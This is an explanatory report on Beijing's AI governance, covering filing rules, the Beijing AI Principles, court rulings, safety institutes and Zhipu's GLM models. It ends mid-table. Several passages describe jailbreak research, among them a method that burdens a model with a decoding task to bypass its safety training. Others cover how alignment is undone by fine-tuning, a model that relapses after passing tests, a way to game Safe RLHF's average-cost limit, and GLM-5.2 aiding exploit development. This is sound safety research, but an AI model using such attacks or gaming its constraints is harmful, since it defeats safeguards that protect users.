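# Beijing's AI principles, frontier labs and role in AI safety dialogues

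## How the city of Beijing governs AI: principles, industrial measures and court rulings

Beijing is the capital of China and the country's largest centre for artificial intelligence. Its companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and its universities and institutes employ many of the Chinese scientists who speak publicly about AI risk. The city has its own AI policy, a budget for it, and a court that hears internet disputes. The municipal government, which has a mayor and a people's congress, is separate from China's national leadership, which foreign newspapers often call "Beijing". It has much narrower powers than the central government (the national leadership, ministries and regulators).

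### Who decides what

The central government sets the rules that a company must satisfy before it offers AI to the public. China has no general AI law yet, but the national planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊（2026.07.01-2026.07.31）* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Ministries have instead written separate rules for separate uses. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) traces these from rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to measures on chatbots that imitate human companionship in 2026. For model developers, the key text is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued with six ministries.

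A city cannot waive any of this, but it can spend money, build computing centres, run trials and help local firms through the national procedures. It can also pass local regulations that fit within national law. Merits & Tree noted, for example, that Hangzhou and Xiamen both published draft AI industry regulations in July 2026.

A company that wants to offer its own model to the public must complete a "filing" (*bei'an*). The requirement applies to services with what the official wording calls "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", roughly anything that could sway what large numbers of people think or do. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that providers apply through the local branch of the internet regulator. The main document is a security self-assessment, which runs to more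 than 100 pages according to Sun (2026) in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. It covers where the training data came from, how the model scores on content tests spanning 31 listed risks, and what the company will do when the model produces something forbidden. The items Sun describes do not include loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system.

The national regulator decides whether a model passes filing. When Mercedes-Benz filed in Beijing for the voice assistant in its electric CLA car, several national authorities reviewed the model, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*. A company that skips filing risks fines, removal from app stores or suspension. One that passes must show users the model's name and filing number and label the model's output.

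Applications that call another provider's filed model, for instance through an API, need only a lighter "registration" (*dengji*), which the local office handles itself.

Companies in Beijing had completed 325 filings for generative AI services by 28 October 2026, according to Beijing Daily Online's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The national total three days later was 1,245, according to CCTV.com's *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so Beijing accounted for about 26 percent. Registrations in the city, which follow a lighter procedure, had reached 352 by 19 November, according to Yicai's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

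The filing count has doubled in a year, from 163 in November 2025, but it is a poor measure of how many serious model developers the city has. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) broke down the 201 models on file that January, when the city's share was 30 percent. Companies had developed 92 independently, and the other 109 were fine-tuned versions of models already on file.

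The city actively helps firms complete the filing process. One-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city's internet office has also set up four "service stations" in different districts, where staff explain the rules and give applications a preliminary check. At a press conference in July 2026, the office's deputy director Li Degang said that the stations would start handling registrations themselves on a trial basis, according to the city government's write-up, Beijing Fabu's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！* (2026). He said his office would spot-check the products and grade each station every year on product quality and the number of registrations.

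That last criterion is strange for a safety check because it rewards a station for giving approval. The national regulator still decides on filings, so the risk is limited to the lighter procedure. The same office also enforces the rules after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, it removed 92,800 pieces of unlawful content and took down 2,337 accounts and 57 apps.

### The Beijing AI Principles

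The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released on 25 May 2019, set out what scientists in the city thought AI developers owed to everyone else. They came out four years before any of these filing rules existed, and they are not a municipal regulation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the city and the science ministry, led the release. The lead drafter was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later set up an AI safety institute in Beijing.

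Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members.

Seven of the 15 principles concern research and development, and most of these are typical of ethics codes of the period: do good, respect privacy and dignity, reduce bias, share the benefits. "Control Risks" is more technical, and under it developers should improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems". Under the three principles on use, users should understand the systems they operate, and people affected by AI should give informed consent, be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens, and get training to cope with the changes.

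The remaining five principles cover governance and are less conventional. One calls for caution about applications that could eliminate many jobs. Another calls for international cooperation "to avoid malicious AI race". The final principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It adds that "Strategic designs should be considered to ensure that AI will always be beneficial".

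In 2019 few documents of this kind mentioned superintelligence. The clause is softly worded, though, and because it appears among the duties of governance, it does not require a laboratory to do anything before training a more capable model.

Three weeks later, on 17 June 2019, a national expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the committee, and its members included Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University. The two texts shared drafters and overlap heavily. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) lists the national principles as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

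On some points the national text goes further than the city's. It has a separate principle on privacy, and it calls for an accountability mechanism that defines the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries, where the Beijing text asks in general terms for systems that are more traceable, auditable and accountable. The national text is vaguer about the long term. It omits the Beijing text's references to general intelligence and superintelligence, and commits only to research "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Both documents also leave room for AI to develop. The Beijing text says that governance should match the state of AI development so as not to hinder proper use.

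Neither set of principles is binding. In 2019 the news site TechNode criticized the Beijing principles because they were not a central government document, lacked concrete steps for implementation, and were hard to take seriously while the Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. But it credited them with naming the risks of superintelligence and with having more substance than the AI principles just published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. TechNode also called their publication in English important, because Baidu and Tencent had until then discussed their principles mostly in Chinese.

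Supporters have two replies. Xinhua reported that Zeng described the text as an expression of "our willingness to create a dialogue", and a text written to open a conversation does not need penalties. A year later, Xue made a stronger claim for the national principles, telling Yicai Global in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* that more AI companies had since released internal management policies based on them. That is some evidence of influence, but a company can adopt a policy without changing what it builds, and Xue was speaking for the committee he chaired. Neither man answered the surveillance objection.

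### From pilot zone to industrial policy

In February 2019, three months before the principles, the science ministry made Beijing China's first national pilot zone for "new-generation" AI. The status gave officials a mandate to run demonstrations and policy experiments that the ministry could copy elsewhere, but it did not exempt the city from national law. Later plans could build on it. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2023 drafting note, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, cites the pilot zone in its first sentence and sets a target of 300 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry by 2025.

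That plan and a companion set of measures on general AI came out on 30 May 2023, at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a yearly technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). A month earlier, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had for the first time called for the development of general AI. The English version of the measures by Beijing Municipal Government (2023) has 21 items in five groups.

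Computing power comes first and seems to have worried the city most. One of the documents called the need for it "urgent". Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the United States had recently restricted their export to China. In the measures, the city promised new public computing centres, a platform to manage capacity across several cloud providers, and a "computing power partnership" to pool and share computing power. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the partnership was to bring together Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, with subsidies and with priority for model teams in the city.

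The city planned to build Chinese-language datasets for training, support legal data trading, and run a crowdsourcing platform where specialists label examples. The measures on models support research into training methods and reasoning, software for AI chips, and more speculative work such as robots and brain-inspired systems. The measures on applications list government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. The computing, data and applications groups consist entirely of support measures.

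Almost all of the safety content is in the supervision group and in one or two items on models. Under the supervision items, officials would keep in regular contact with companies and help them through the security assessments and algorithm filings that national rules already require. The city also promises stronger data protection, and training and a service platform for research ethics. In the Zhongguancun technology district, it would try out "inclusive and prudent" supervision, an official phrase for regulating new products lightly at first.

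The promise of open platforms for evaluating large models is more interesting from a safety point of view. In Heide's reading, the city wanted independent non-profit bodies to write the tests. Heide also highlights a call for work on "intent alignment", which means making a model do what people intend. The city wanted research on both, but none of the 21 items requires a developer to run a particular test or to hold back a model that fails one.

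The companion plan, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), comes a little closer to regulating AI. It calls for an evaluation system that sorts AI by level and category, and for outside experts to check the ethics reviews of high-risk research. In 2023, Heide thought it was an open question whether the city would build strong oversight, but the plans that followed suggest that it had other priorities.

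In 2024, three municipal departments issued the next plan, on applying AI across the economy, which CSET translated as *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). In October 2025, the city's sub-centre, a new administrative district in the east, circulated draft measures, Beijing Municipal Government's *北京城市副中心关于支持"人工智能+"创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*. The draft offers companies vouchers for computing power and data, and up to one million yuan for completing a national filing for a model and putting the model to good use. In January 2026, the mayor, Yin Yong, told the municipal congress about new pilot bases for AI in healthcare, manufacturing and science, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026).

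The city's main plan of 2026, dated 23 July, covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) summarises the plan under four headings, which are technology, applications, industry and ecosystem. Each district must pick one priority area, and the city will support one-person companies that rely on agents as well as "token factories", data centres that sell model output in bulk. Safety is not one of the four headings. According to Beijing Fabu, the city's internet office discussed security at the launch in terms of existing national rules, mainly those on labelling AI content and the new measures on human-like chatbots. Labelling does not prevent agents from deleting files or spending money without being told to.

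The subsidies come with some conditions. In Yizhuang, the development zone in the south-east of the city, companies can reclaim 30 percent of their computing costs, or 40 percent if they use Chinese chips, Sun reports. The zone also pays up to half of an organisation's bill for using somebody else's model, capped at five million yuan. The model must have a national filing, according to the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's guide to the scheme, *2026年上半年人工智能"模型券"办事指南*.

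Sun sees this as a system that steers companies toward the state's goals without having to order them. This view has some merit, although the sums are modest. The "model vouchers" total 100 million yuan a year, while AI companies in Beijing raised more than 95 billion yuan from investors in the first half of 2026. The money probably matters far more to a small firm than to a leading laboratory. Where there is a safety condition, it only repeats the national filing requirement.

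### The Beijing Internet Court

Beijing judges have had to settle questions that neither the city's measures nor the national rules cover in detail. The Beijing Internet Court opened in September 2018 and hears disputes that arise online. Since November 2025 its remit has also included disputes over data ownership, personal information, virtual property and unfair competition on the internet. Its rulings are not binding precedent, but other judges read them, and several of its AI cases were the first of their kind in China.

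The best-known case began in February 2023, when a man surnamed Li made a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. He posted it on a social network. A woman surnamed Liu then used the picture to illustrate a poem and removed the watermark that identified him, and Li sued her.

The court found that the picture reflected Li's own intellectual effort and personal choices. It therefore ruled that the picture was a work of art under copyright law, that the program was a tool, and that the rights belonged to the person who used it. People's Court Daily's *以"首善担当"回应"国之大者"* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Zhu Ge, who called human effort and individual choice the foundation of such protection. The case mattered mainly for its rule, as the court only ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

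Under this test, a person who cannot show the effort gets no protection. In June 2026, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊（2026.06.01-2026.06.30）* (2026) listed a decision by the Guangzhou Internet Court, which refused to treat an AI illustration as a work because the claimant had too little proof of how it was made. The court and the facts differ from those in Li's case, but the decision narrows what people can conclude from Li's victory. People who want to claim rights in AI pictures in China have good reason to keep their prompts and drafts.

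In April 2024 the Beijing court decided the country's first case about an AI copy of a voice. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software firm. The firm used them to make a text-to-speech product, and the actor later heard her voice in videos she had never recorded. The Civil Code already protects a person's voice much as it protects their image, so the dispute was about whether that protection covers a synthetic version. The court's test was whether the public, or listeners in the relevant field, could connect the AI voice with her from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking, and it found that they could.

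The defendants also argued that they had permission, but the judges held that the rights to a recording do not include the right to build an artificial voice from it. They ordered an apology and required the media company and the software firm to pay 250,000 yuan in damages. Businesses that later used or sold the product were not at fault and owed no damages. The court has since treated faces slightly differently. In a face-swapping case that People's Court Daily describes, it held that processing a video of someone without permission violated their rights over personal information.

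A ruling the court published in November 2026 goes beyond both of these lines, because in this one a platform had to account for its use of AI. The national labelling rules give platforms a reason to look for unlabelled AI text, and detection software makes mistakes. A user surnamed Tang posted an answer on a platform that requires creators to label AI content. The platform decided that the answer was AI-generated, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, appealed without success and sued for breach of contract. The platform said that software and then a human reviewer had checked the text, and that it didn't have to explain how because the method was a trade secret.

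The Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026) reports that the court accepted the platform's contractual right to police AI content but required a reasonable basis for any penalty. Tang could not fairly be asked for drafts of an answer typed on the spot, because nobody keeps them, whereas the platform controlled the software and its results. The platform therefore had to offer evidence or a suitable explanation, and it had given neither. The court ordered it to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records. Platforms must now explain their detection in terms users can follow and say how users can get mistakes corrected.

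On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, also issued 24 articles of guidance for all courts on AI disputes. Its *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) describes the guidance as drawn from trial experience. The guidance ties liability to control. Cheng (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, explains that a chatbot provider need not foresee and block every infringing output, but must act once the rights holder gives notice. Victims of faked sexual images can ask for an injunction before a full trial. If a company refuses without good reason to produce relevant records it holds, a court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. Developers who give away code and openly describe its functions and security risks may escape liability. The court deliberately left questions on which there is no consensus yet to be settled after judges have seen more cases.

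## The research institutes that study AI safety in Beijing

A handful of institutions in Beijing do the kind of alignment research and testing that the city's 2023 measures called for, but none of them can stop a company from releasing a model. The city helped found BAAI and supervises a smaller institute, Beijing-AISI. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua do much of the deeper technical and policy work.

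### BAAI

China's science ministry and the Beijing city government jointly announced the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018 and brought in universities and companies, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). The municipal science commission launched it with Haidian, the district where many of Beijing's universities are. Its first dean was Huang Tiejun, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

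BAAI began largely as a way to pay scientists. It promised to support 100 scientists a year until 2021 with more than 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) each per year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). The Beijing Municipal Government says BAAI contributed to more than 1,470 papers in its first three years.

BAAI became known abroad for Wu Dao, a series of large models. The second version, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on Wu Dao, later founded Moonshot.

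The US government put BAAI on the Entity List on 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses it of acquiring American technology to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large models and advanced chips for defence. It gives no examples. Under the rule, anyone sending BAAI an item covered by US export law, including some goods made abroad, needs a licence, and officials refuse applications by default. The agencies on the responsible committee can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but must agree unanimously to remove one.

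BAAI, now headed by Wang Zhongyuan, called the decision a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, BAAI described itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution". "Private" may describe its legal form, but a ministry and a city government founded it. Neither the accusation nor the denial came with much evidence. The harm to safety work is easier to see. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) argued that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks.

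BAAI's main recent safety project is FlagSafe, a platform it released in May 2026 with Peking University and several other universities and institutes. According to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), the platform gathers research on attacking models, defending them and examining their inner workings. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

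### Beijing-AISI and Zeng Yi

Zeng Yi, lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, directs Beijing-AISI, which a municipal bureau supervises. He is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, says that Beijing-AISI functions like an AI safety institute for the municipality. Britain and the United States announced such institutes in 2023 to test advanced models.

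Beijing-AISI says it is building evaluation systems and "Safe AI Foundational Models" with partners. Its published research is narrower and deals mostly with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. In one 2025 paper, researchers ran ten jailbreak attacks against nine language models and compared their own defence, Jailbreak Antidote, with six others.

While the model is running, the defence shifts about 5 percent of the model's internal states, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Operators can adjust the strength of the shift. The institute reports strong safety gains, no added delay and little harm to ordinary tasks. This is useful engineering, but the experiment compares defences and does not establish whether any particular model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon.

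Another of its papers describes an attack that first gives a model a laborious task, such as decoding a message with a character map. The researchers found that the extra work kept the model's safety training from taking effect. The attack requires no access to the model's inner workings, so it could in principle work on a commercial chatbot.

The Institute of Automation also leads a city "key laboratory" on AI safety and superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Peking University and Beijing Normal University are partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

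### Safe RLHF at Peking University

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University works on training safer models. The university's LLM Safety Alignment Center lists the BeaverTails dataset and the Safe RLHF training method among its products. Researchers in China and abroad have built on both.

The method is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference combines how helpful an answer is with how harmful it is. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal, but also more dangerous.

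*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked annotators for separate judgements. They labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other more often this way, 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and about 67 percent on safety, against 62 percent when they gave one overall preference.

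The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, C, which gives positive scores to harmful replies and negative scores to safe ones. The language model then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's reply, and E is the average over prompts and replies. The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stronger condition.

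To solve the problem they put the limit into the objective, with a multiplier λ that acts as a price on harm:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(y, x)] + λ(E[C(y, x)] + d)

Training alternates between updating θ, the language model's parameters, and λ, the weight on cost. The model improves its replies with λ held fixed, and then λ rises if average cost is over the limit or falls if it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update for λ as ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + αλₖJ, where J is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit and α is a step size.

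An example with invented numbers shows why λ has to change. Suppose a model can answer a risky question in three ways, d is zero, and each reply's score is its reward minus λ times its cost.

| Reply | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 4 | +2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Careful partial answer | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

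When λ is 0, harm carries no penalty and the model gives full instructions. The average cost is then +2, which is over the limit, so λ rises, and at λ = 1 the model gives the careful answer. If λ were fixed at 2, the model would refuse, which is safe but useless. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and the extreme ones sacrificed either helpfulness or safety. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than a λ that changed during training.

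The example also exposes a weakness. A model that gives full instructions one time in three and the careful answer otherwise has an average cost of exactly zero, so it meets the limit, yet it earns more reward (3.33) than a model that is always careful (3). Setting d to 1 fixes this, because always giving the careful answer then becomes the best the model can do, but a developer would have to know in advance how strict to be.

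Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's first Llama model. From the second round on, they added new prompts from their own attacks on the model. The share of replies that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. However, the group wrote part of the test itself, and the experiments covered only single questions and answers, not long conversations or tasks in which the model acts on a computer, which give it more ways to do harm.

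Later researchers have mostly challenged Safe RLHF's reliance on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its cost limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model, so that many mild replies cannot mask a few terrible ones.

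They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. After ordinary fine-tuning, 55 percent of its replies were safe, compared with 93 percent after Safe RLHF and 97 percent after a version that concentrates on the worst cases. That version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, though, and the cost model that judged the replies had also been used to train the systems. On a separate set of attack prompts with an outside judge, the worst-case version beat Safe RLHF 28.6 percent of the time, lost 24.9 percent and tied on the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so Safe RLHF has held up fairly well.

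Other successors change the procedure. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. Dai and colleagues had found the simplest form of fixed penalty inferior. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

### Whether aligned models drift back

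Developers use far less data to align a model than to build it, and Yang's group suspected that this makes the alignment fragile. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to what they learned in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on ordinary text. The paper's 2025 version won a Best Paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

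Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it compactly. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data were a million times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly a million times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more. Their derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and they name this assumption as its main theoretical weakness.

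The first experiment tested whether it is easier to undo alignment than to continue it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forwards) and later versions on answers from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss, the measure of error, in all 27 comparisons. In one comparison, using the 7-billion-parameter model on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards.

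On the safety data, however, some gaps are very small, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss might partly mean that the earlier models wrote simpler text. The pattern is consistent but is indirect evidence of a pull towards pre-training.

The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. The group trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models, across three sizes up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pre-training. If that trend continued, frontier models would show an even steeper initial drop, but they are far larger than the models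 tested, and Ji and colleagues leave the question open.

The finding matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and retrain. Ji and colleagues warn that better methods for reversing alignment would make such models much easier to misuse.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, returned to the problem with newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and Dong work at Tsinghua, and Beijing's Nova programme for young scientists partly funded the work. They too found that safe models quickly lost their safety when retrained on unsafe answers. But when training had made a model misbehave broadly, a few further steps on harmless data largely repaired it. "Resisting alignment" is therefore slightly misleading, since bad behaviour that comes from fine-tuning is fragile too.

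Huang and colleagues also found that varied training data helps models stay safe. They trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many different styles. The models trained on the least varied answers lost their safety fastest during later training, even when that training had nothing to do with safety.

Huang and colleagues' most worrying result came from training models on one behaviour, reversing it until the scores were back near the starting level, and then training on the original behaviour again. Models with a longer first stage relearned it faster, even though the models' scores after the reversal were similar, so the reversal had left something in place that the scores did not show. Elasticity alone does not explain this. The result means that a misaligned model can pass a behavioural test after repair and still need only a few steps of malicious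 training to relapse. These findings come from small models and one kind of fine-tuning, and the researchers do not know whether they hold at industrial scale.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples. The examples most likely to trigger a reversal are those whose target answer differs most from what the aligned model would have written, so developers can use this difference to decide which examples to leave out.

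### I-AIIG and CnAISDA

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) works on policy. Its head, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Singer and colleagues, I-AIIG makes recommendations for Chinese AI rules, analyses other countries' rules, and organises international conferences, some of which deal with frontier risks. Xue also led the drafting of a 2024 report by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

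In February 2025 I-AIIG co-hosted the event where the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its public debut, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some accounts date the association to June 2025, probably because Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study of it on 16 June.

After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to become the national counterpart. Rival institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, some with websites that already claimed the role. A network spared the government from choosing among them. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a name close to the association's eventual Chinese name.

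The association's Beijing-based members include Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number it uses, BAAI, and two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter center's membership is surprising because it has done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to handle coordination or to represent industrial development. The association's name also includes both "safety" and "development", in that order in English and in the reverse order in Chinese.

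CnAISDA describes itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it lacks most of the British institute's resources and responsibilities. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year, more than 100 full-time staff and the job of testing advanced models. When Singer and colleagues wrote, CnAISDA appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Its main function was to represent China abroad and serve as a contact for foreign institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is close to the association, said it had government support, but nobody has made clear which department gave that support or what authority it carried.

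Singer and colleagues nevertheless think its members may be influencing China's leadership. They point to a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. People like Xue have direct access to officials, and academics are a normal channel for policy ideas in China. Singer and colleagues also interviewed dozens of people for the study.

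The timing is weaker evidence of the association's influence than it looks. The session took place only two months after the launch in Paris, and the party had already set the goal of an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, before the association existed. The association's leading figures had been advising the state for years. They may well have shaped both decisions, but that influence would be their own, and the association could simply be a new title for them. Singer and colleagues partly concede this, since they expect the association's real effect to come through its existing members. They also suspect that the leadership backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remained the priority at home.

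The association's members already do some of the testing that it does not. BAAI and CAICT have both evaluated models on subjects ranging from content the government dislikes to dangerous chemistry, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of such tests sometimes hard to judge. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new batch of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

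## How Beijing's AI companies test and release their models

Safety assessments like CAICT's are voluntary. Apart from the security self-assessment for national filing, companies decide what to test before a release and whether to share the results with anyone outside.

Two Beijing companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, publish open-weight models close to the frontier. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. It listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its shares had risen nearly 820 percent by mid-June, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023.

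Among the city's other well-known developers, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. Baidu long defended closed models but published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 family in June 2025. Baichuan turned to medical AI. 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and moved into services for businesses.

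### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish a framework explaining how they would do this by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu did not publish one in time.

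Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. The Beijing signatories included Baidu and Zhipu. The companies promised to red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and study frontier risks. These promises are easier to keep than the Seoul commitments, because a company can meet them without deciding when a model would be too dangerous to release.

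### GLM-5.3

Zhipu faced that decision in the summer of 2026. It had published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model. CAISI (2026) found that the model's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. The safeguards also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

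Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Zhipu wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

That was only partly an accident. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, locates the surprise in the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack. The model card's scores show how much that skill grew:

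| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
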